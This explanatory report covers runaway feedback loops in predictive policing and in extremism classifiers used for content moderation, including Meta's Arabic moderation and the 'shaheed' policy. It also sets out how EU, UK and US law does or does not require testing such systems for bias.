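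They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sells place-based forecasts, on the police records. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted.

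According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it excludes drug crime from its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Oakland study therefore shows what the algorithm does with biased records, but not how PredPol's customers used it.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

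If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. If 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B uncover a crime, B eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data wherever the police are. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for A's long-run share of patrols, x:

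x = (1 + κ) ÷ 2 − √[((1 + κ) ÷ 2)² − λκ]

Here λ is A's fair share of patrols, 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6%. κ is the weighted rate of reported crime in both areas together, divided by the weighted difference between their rates of discovered crime. If reported crimes carry half the weight in the data, A gets 46.4% of patrols, which is close to its fair share. A's share falls to 37.6% if they carry a tenth of the weight, and to 9.0% if they carry a hundredth.

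The proposed remedy changes the data without changing the algorithm. The system records only some of the crimes that officers discover, with probabilities chosen to offset the uneven patrols. In the paper's model, this stops the runaway feedback loop and lets the police learn the true crime rates.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

FRA simulated the loop in the same 2022 study as its offensive-speech experiment. The simulated city had two districts with equal crime rates, but the first began with 20% of the patrols and the second with 80%. A police visit made a crime five times as likely to be discovered. When the software allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the 20/80 split never changed. When a naive Bayes model made the forecasts, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

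The model also entered a runaway feedback loop when both districts began with the same number of patrols. In five of ten runs, it ended up sending every patrol to the first district, and in the other five, to the second. This took between 75 and more than 400 weeks. There was no real difference between the districts, so the model had amplified random variation. Logistic regression behaved the same way.

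Reports from residents slowed the feedback loop if people in both districts were equally likely to report crime. But if crime rates were similar and people in one district were more than twice as likely to report it, most patrols could go to the district with less crime.

A second simulation covered 25 areas and concentrated patrols on the apparent hot spots. Even when the historical records matched the true crime rates exactly, the software overestimated crime in the hot spots within a year, so cleaning the historical data was not enough. Regularisation, which adds a mathematical penalty to prevent extreme predictions, had some success. FRA thought the most promising approach was to combine it with more crime reporting and Ensign and colleagues' remedy.

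These simulations were fully automatic, whereas real police commanders can overrule a forecast. But FRA's advice to keep a source of new data that the model has not influenced also applies to other systems.

### How removed posts become training examples

Moderation has a similar loop, because decisions about flagged posts become labels for the next version of the classifier. In its response to an Oversight Board opinion, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), Meta says that reviewers' decisions train and refine its classifiers. Meta prioritizes posts for review by how severe the possible violation is, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

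Meta also deliberately sends reviewers posts that its models handle badly. This can correct false flags. If a reviewer restores a post about prayer, the platform gains the kind of harmless example that training sets often lack. Misses are harder to correct, because a politely worded white supremacist post with a low score may never reach a reviewer unless a user reports it.

The feedback loop is most dangerous if a platform automatically removes a post and then stores it as an example of extremism without anyone checking it. If the post was harmless, the next classifier will learn from the mistake. By contrast, when police patrol one area too heavily, most of the crimes they record there may still be real.

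Something like this has happened in research on toxicity, which is a different task. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how researchers labeled training data with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective, then used Perspective again to evaluate the models trained on those labels. If Perspective wrongly scored a reclaimed slur as toxic, a model that copied the mistake would do better in the evaluation.

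Replacing human reviewers with language models creates a similar risk. If the reviewing model shares the classifier's associations between Islam and violence, it will approve mistaken removals, and its approval will look like independent confirmation.

### Two communities with the same violation rate

A feedback loop can preserve a false difference between communities even if reviewers never make a mistake. In this invented example, two communities each post 100,000 items, and 1% of each community's items break the rules. The platform reviews random items from both, but twice as many from community A.

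| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Items posted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Items that break the rules | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items reviewed at random | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that an item is reviewed | 10% | 5% |
| Violations found ÷ chance of review | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the platform divides its next 15,000 reviews in proportion to the violations it found, A gets 10,000 and B gets 5,000 again. The two-to-one ratio continues indefinitely, much like FRA's 20/80 split. If the platform adds only the violations to its training set, A's vocabulary will also appear in twice as many new extremist examples as B's.

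A small real difference in violation rates makes the gap in reviews grow. If A's violation rate were 1.1% and the platform reallocated reviews after each round, the ratio of A's reviews to B's would increase by a tenth each time. After ten rounds, A would get more than five times as many reviews as B.

The last row of the table corrects the error by dividing the number of violations found in each community by the chance that an item was reviewed. Each item from A had a one in ten chance of review, so each violation found there represents ten. Each violation found in B represents 20, because items there had a one in 20 chance. Both communities therefore have an estimated 1,000 violations, and the platform has no reason to watch A more closely. The platform can use the same weights when it retrains the classifier.

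### Random review and appeals

Weighting works only if every post has some chance of review. Suppose a platform reviews all 1,000 posts above its threshold and finds 600 violations. It also reviews a random 1% of the 99,000 posts below the threshold and finds two. Each of those two represents 100 posts, so the estimated total is 600 + 200, or 800. The 200 is very uncertain because it is based on only two violations, and the true number below the threshold could easily be from about 24 to 720. But if the platform had reviewed nothing below the threshold, weighting could not have revealed those violations.

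A platform should therefore use some of its reviews to check randomly chosen posts, whatever their scores, including posts it has removed. These reviews provide the fresh data that FRA recommends. Police could also patrol at random, and Ensign and colleagues point out that this would reveal the true crime rates in their model. However, random patrols would expose more residents to stops and searches. Random review of public posts mostly takes reviewers' time, so the safeguard is easier to use in moderation than in policing.

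Random review doesn't correct biased labels, so the platform still needs reviewers who know dialects such as Palestinian Arabic. They should judge each post without seeing the classifier's score.

Appeals can uncover wrongful removals that nobody selected for review, but they miss those that users don't appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two communities. If users appeal 20% of the removals in one community and 5% in the other, and all the appeals succeed, the platform will record 200 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. It may conclude that its classifier makes four times as many mistakes with the first community's posts. Users may not appeal because they distrust the platform, don't understand the notice or fear drawing attention to themselves.

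Appeals also need a decision that is independent of the classifier. Quartz reported that during the Israel-Hamas war, Meta removed a post and rejected the user's appeal automatically, both times because of a classifier score. If Meta had used the failed appeal to confirm the original label, it would have counted the classifier's mistake twice.

### What the 77% figure measured

Meta's Arabic moderation shows how hard it is to identify a feedback loop from outside the company. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* reports the best-known figure, which comes from an internal Facebook document of December 2020. According to the document, the algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. Facebook said that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

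The 77% is most likely a share of flags or removals, as Macdonald and colleagues describe it, not the false positive rate for Arabic posts.

The 77% figure suggests that most of Facebook's Arabic terrorism flags were wrong, but a coin flip would have done much worse, contrary to WIRED's description. If one post in 1,000 were terrorist content, about 99.9% of the posts flagged by a coin flip would be harmless. At the same base rate, a classifier that caught 90% of terrorist content would reach the 77% figure by wrongly flagging only 0.3% of harmless posts. Without an equivalent figure for English, we can't tell from this one whether the classifier treated Arabic speakers worse.

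Reports on the leaked documents also differ about appeals. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published in Arab News, reported that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. WIRED's "nearly half" referred to disabled advertiser accounts whose owners appealed. Both figures exclude people who did not appeal.

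ISD, a research organisation that reviewed some of the documents, found that Facebook's technology was also failing to detect terrorist content and violent hate speech in Arabic. Raising the threshold would have caused it to miss more of these posts.

### Arabic and Hebrew in the 2022 review

After the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta commissioned a human rights review from the consultancy BSR, which examined Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases and interviewed staff and affected people. According to Lawfare, the September 2022 review identified several causes of problems in moderation, including a shortage of Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers and Meta's obligations under US terrorist designations. Meta also had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

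Hostile speech is a different category from extremism, but the imbalance matters for any audit. If Meta uses a classifier to screen only Arabic posts, only people who write in Arabic can have their posts wrongly flagged by it, and hostile posts in Hebrew are more likely to stay up. An auditor who tested only the Arabic classifier's error rates would miss this difference, because it comes from the company's choice of where to use a classifier.

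BSR also found evidence consistent with a feedback loop. The Intercept quotes its conclusion that the Arabic training data, which came from human reviewers' assessments, probably reproduced errors those reviewers made because they lacked linguistic and cultural knowledge. BSR inferred this and did not test it by retraining the classifier with corrected labels to see whether it made fewer errors.

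The most notorious mistake was Facebook's ban on #AlAqsa. Associated Press reported in 2021 that Facebook blamed its algorithms, but BSR found that a worker at an outsourcing company had put the hashtag on a blocklist, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it did find unintentional bias in how policy and practice affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers.

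In its 2022 response, Meta said it had launched a Hebrew hostile speech classifier since the events of May 2021. The company also needs to be able to compare the accuracy of its Hebrew and Arabic classifiers. According to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, internal documents show that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for enforcement in Hebrew. Meta said it had other accuracy checks, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

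Later research also suggests that many of the 2021 removals were wrong. A team led by Walid Magdy examined 448 deleted Arabic Facebook posts about the conflict and judged that more than half had not broken the rules, according to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025). This figure, like the 77%, is a share of removed posts.

### "Shaheed"

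For years, Meta removed any post that called someone on its list of dangerous people a "shaheed", even if the post was a news report or condemned the person. Meta thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) distinguishes removals the rule required from mistakes in applying it.

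In one of the Board's examples, a post complains about the state of a road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in the road's name. Meta's rule required removing this post. In another example, someone calls a relative killed in a terrorist attack a "shaheed" and condemns the attackers, who are on the list. The rule allowed this post, but the Board thought it was more likely to be wrongly removed because the word was almost automatically associated with a violation.

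An ordinary accuracy test would count only the second removal as an error. A classifier that removed the complaint about the road would have followed the policy correctly, and more training on the same labels would make it remove such posts more reliably. The examples from 2021 and the "shaheed" opinion need different repairs:

| Problem | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook blocks #AlAqsa | A worker's decision | Better checks on the blocklist |
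| Meta removes the complaint about the road | Policy | Change the rule, then relabel old examples |
| Meta removes the tribute to a victim | A reviewer's or classifier's mistake | Find out which one erred, then retrain that person or model |
| A classifier errs more on Palestinian Arabic | Probably reviewers' mistakes in the training data | Have speakers of the dialect correct the labels |
| Meta screens Arabic but not Hebrew | The company's choice of where to use classifiers | Equivalent tools and tests in both languages |

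The Board recommended that Meta allow "shaheed" unless the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Meta would still allow news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation that contained such a signal. A minority of members disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify attackers and attract recruits. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals to justify relaxing it.

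The Board's research can't fully settle this disagreement. Of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word after the attacks of October 2023, only two supported Hamas. But researchers could see only posts that were still online, and Meta may already have removed many of the worst ones.

Meta tested the proposed rule on a sample of real posts and accepted it in July 2024. It had also begun to measure accuracy for separate types of violation within its policy on dangerous organisations, not just for the policy as a whole as before. This should make poor decisions about one word easier to detect, even when average accuracy is good. But Meta again declined to publish classifier results by language or region.

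### The position in 2026

The new rule appears to have let more people use the word. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports the Oversight Board data team's finding that daily posts containing "shaheed" with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. This before-and-after comparison does not measure the classifier's error rate, and events in the news may explain some of the rise.

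The digital rights group 7amleh found fewer complaints about the word "shaheed" after July 2024. *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analysed 3,520 cases that users submitted to the group between 2021 and 2025. Only 17 involved the word, too few to show how much Meta's moderation improved. Of the 1,144 cases in which the researchers could identify the rule Meta had applied, 57% concerned dangerous organisations and individuals.

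The study has the same weakness as appeals data, because it includes only people who believed Meta had wronged them and knew where to report it. Its total of 926 reversed decisions also conflicts with its figures for the periods before and after 7 October 2023, which add up to only 347. The cases are useful for finding problems to investigate, but they can't provide an error rate for Arabic posts.

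Disputes over policy have also continued. In late 2024, two Syrian users shared content from leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a UN-listed group, shortly before it led the overthrow of the Assad government. The Oversight Board later asked Meta to restore both posts because they were newsworthy. A classifier that flagged the posts as content from a listed group would have identified the group correctly, so retraining it to stop recognising the group would be the wrong fix.

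To find out whether its classifiers still treat Arabic speakers worse, Meta would have to have qualified speakers judge a random sample of Arabic and Hebrew posts, including removed ones, under both the old and new rules. It could then report classifier mistakes separately from removals the policy required.

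## What the law requires of police forces and of platforms

EU law does not expressly require Meta to run such a test on Arabic and Hebrew posts. The EU's rules for some police software come much closer to requiring one, but most of them won't apply until December 2027.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, interests or movements.

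The ban has an exception, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "solely" also narrows the ban, because a system that uses other evidence as well to estimate someone's risk of offending is classed as high-risk instead of illegal.

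The ban covers predictions about people. A map of likely burglary locations predicts no individual's behaviour, so place-based tools appear to fall outside it. They also appear to fall outside the high-risk list for law enforcement, which covers five uses:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detectors and similar tools;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing someone's risk of offending, if not solely from profiling, or their personality or past criminal behaviour; and
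- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

This is a serious gap, because the research on runaway feedback loops mostly concerns place-based tools.

### What developers of high-risk police systems must check

Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must suit the setting where police will use the system and the people they will use it on. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially in feedback loops, "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

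Anyone who sells such a system to police must first test it, using measures and thresholds they chose in advance. Their technical file must include datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how people labelled it, much as Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The file must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom police will use it.

Together these duties cover most of a data audit. But the Act doesn't set a figure for "sufficiently representative" or a maximum gap between groups, or specify whether error rates or precision should be equal across groups. Developers must state what their data are supposed to measure, but they have to recognise for themselves that arrests are a poor measure of crime.

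Developers mostly check their own compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) indicates that only biometric systems, among those on the Act's list of sensitive uses, can currently need an assessment by an outside body. The police force must separately assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the supervisory authority.

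The 2026 regulation amended the AI Act. It kept the ban and the main data requirements but delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting offending solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data in bias checks | Summer 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new police systems | 2 December 2027 |
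| High-risk duties for police systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A force that buys a biased tool in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before these duties apply. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change in design. In the meantime, a 2016 EU directive on police data bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as race or religion, but doesn't set out how to test for such discrimination.

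EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, welcomed the survival of the rights assessments but warned that they could be narrowed to privacy, because police and other public bodies can now refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the work. A rights assessment could then describe in detail how a force stores its data and barely mention wrongful suspicion of Muslims.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

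EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias. This exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendments extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. A platform can now rely on it to test a moderation classifier for bias.

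The organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first; and
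- its records explain why it needed the data.

Under the first condition, a platform must consider template tests and synthetic posts before it collects data on users' religions. It would still have good grounds for collecting this data, since template tests can miss bias and synthetic posts can contain stereotypes.

The ban on sharing makes outside audits harder. An independent researcher who wanted to repeat a platform's comparison of Muslim and non-Muslim users would probably have to work from the results or collect separate data. The ban protects users from a leak of their religion, but it means outsiders have to trust the platform's figures.

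The exception permits bias checks but does not require them, and the amended Act states explicitly that it creates no such duty for systems outside the high-risk category. When the Commission proposed the extension, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but listed this use of sensitive data among their main concerns, according to Mondaq. EDRi believes the final text weakens or complicates the safeguards.

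### Why a moderation classifier is usually not high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include content moderation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the list as exhaustive, so a system with no listed use is not high-risk merely because it affects many people's rights. The Act's high-risk requirements for representative data and bias checks therefore do not apply when a platform uses an extremism classifier to enforce its own rules.

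The classification depends on what the developer intends the system for, so the same model can become high-risk when someone sells it to the police for profiling. A private company that does the profiling on behalf of the police is also covered. According to the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not change the classification.

Under the 2026 amendments, any assessment of AI built into the largest platforms starts with the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises any remaining duties under the AI Act.

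### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to free expression and to the right not to be discriminated against. They must also consider how their moderation systems affect these risks, and then take reasonable measures to reduce them, such as testing and adapting their algorithms.

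Every year, an independent auditor paid by the platform checks whether the platform has met its duties. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and later publish the audit report and its own risk assessment, though it can remove confidential information. This outside audit is stronger than what the AI Act provides for most police systems. But the auditor judges compliance with the law, which doesn't require anyone to compare false positive rates by religion.

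Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may make mistakes. The largest platforms must break these figures down by the official languages of EU countries. Arabic isn't one of them, so Meta can comply without publishing the figures for Arabic, which matter most in the disputes over its Arabic moderation.

Since October 2025, independent researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study these risks. A researcher could ask for a random sample of Arabic posts, including removed ones, with the classifier's scores. The platform can object that the request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and may suggest other data instead.

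The Act also requires a platform that removes a post to explain why and disclose whether it used automation. Except on small platforms, the user then has at least six months to complain, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated tools. If the Quartz report is right that Meta removed a post and rejected the appeal automatically, rejecting an EU user's appeal that way would break this rule. The same limit applies if Meta uses language models to review complaints.

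An appeal can restore one person's post, but the platform doesn't have to correct the training data that caused the mistake. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

### The Terrorist Content Online Regulation

Under the EU regulation that defines terrorist content, a national authority can decide that a platform is exposed to such content, for example after the platform has received two final removal orders within 12 months. The platform must then take measures against terrorist content and apply them diligently and without discrimination.

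A platform that uses automated tools must provide safeguards to ensure accuracy and avoid removing lawful material, particularly "human oversight and verification". The authority can't force a platform to use automated tools. Users can complain about removals made under these measures, and the platform has to restore posts it removed without justification.

This non-discrimination duty is the EU duty that most directly addresses biased extremism classifiers, but it doesn't specify any test. A platform could have a person confirm every removal and still never compare its errors on Arabic and French posts. To enforce the duty, an authority would need to ask for error rates by language and subject.

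### The United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, public bodies must consider how their decisions could affect people of different races, religions and sexes. The Court of Appeal applied this equality duty to AI in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The court accepted that the refusal was understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty.

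The judges ruled that the force broke the law by not trying to find out whether the software was biased. They did not find that it was biased. They also rejected the argument that it was enough for an officer to check each match before acting. If a UK police unit bought an extremism classifier, the same reasoning would require it to investigate religious bias, even if a person read every flagged post.

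Private platforms do not have this duty. The Equality Act 2010 forbids them to discriminate in providing a service, but a user would generally have to bring a claim and show a pattern that only the platform can see. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, platforms must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorist content. They must also have particular regard to free expression and let users complain about removals. None of these duties expressly requires a platform to compare a classifier's errors by race or religion.

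The Online Safety Act also lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorist content. Accreditation depends on minimum standards of accuracy, which could include separate error rates for different languages.

### The United States

In the United States, the Constitution limits the police but generally not private companies. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and stops, and the Fourteenth guarantees equal protection. But since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, anyone claiming racial discrimination under that guarantee has had to prove a discriminatory purpose, so unequal error rates alone are not enough. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment can protect. Section 230, a federal law, also shields platforms from most lawsuits over removed posts.

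### One biased model, two users

Suppose that in 2028 a developer sells the same extremism classifier to a police unit in an EU country and to a very large platform. The classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts that contain an Islamic phrase and 0.56% of other harmless posts, as in the invented example at the beginning. The police unit uses it to score accounts linked to an open investigation, while the platform uses it to remove posts.

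The unit's use of the system counts as profiling during an investigation, so the system is high-risk. It would be illegal for the unit to use the scores alone to predict which account holders would commit an attack. If the unit scored only individual posts so that it could ask platforms to remove them, the system might not be high-risk, because it would arguably not be evaluating people.

| | Police unit | Platform |
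|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The developer, before the sale; the unit also assesses effects on rights | The platform assesses risks every year, and an outside auditor checks its compliance |
| On what data | Data sufficiently representative of the people the unit will score | The law does not specify |
| Results by group | Accuracy for relevant groups | Accuracy by official EU language |
| Who may see the results | The supervisory authority, and equality bodies that need them | The Commission and the auditor; the public sees an edited report, and approved researchers can request data |
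| What the affected person learns | Possibly nothing, because police can withhold information | That the platform removed the post, why, and how to appeal |

The developer of the police version should discover the ninefold gap if it treats Muslims as a relevant group and tests enough of their harmless posts. It would then have to take appropriate measures to reduce the gap. But the public would probably never see the result, because police systems are listed in a closed section of the EU's database of high-risk AI. A national equality body could request the documents, though since the 2026 amendments, its requests under the AI Act go through the supervisory authority.

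The platform could miss the gap. Its overall false positive rate is only 1%, and a breakdown by official language would group devotional posts in French or German with all other posts in those languages. An approved researcher might find the gap by comparing harmless posts with and without Islamic phrases.

The developer may already have measured the gap for the police, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to share those results with the platform. The platform could demand them in its contract. It would still have to repeat the test on its own posts, because accounts in a terrorism investigation differ greatly from a random sample of the platform's users.
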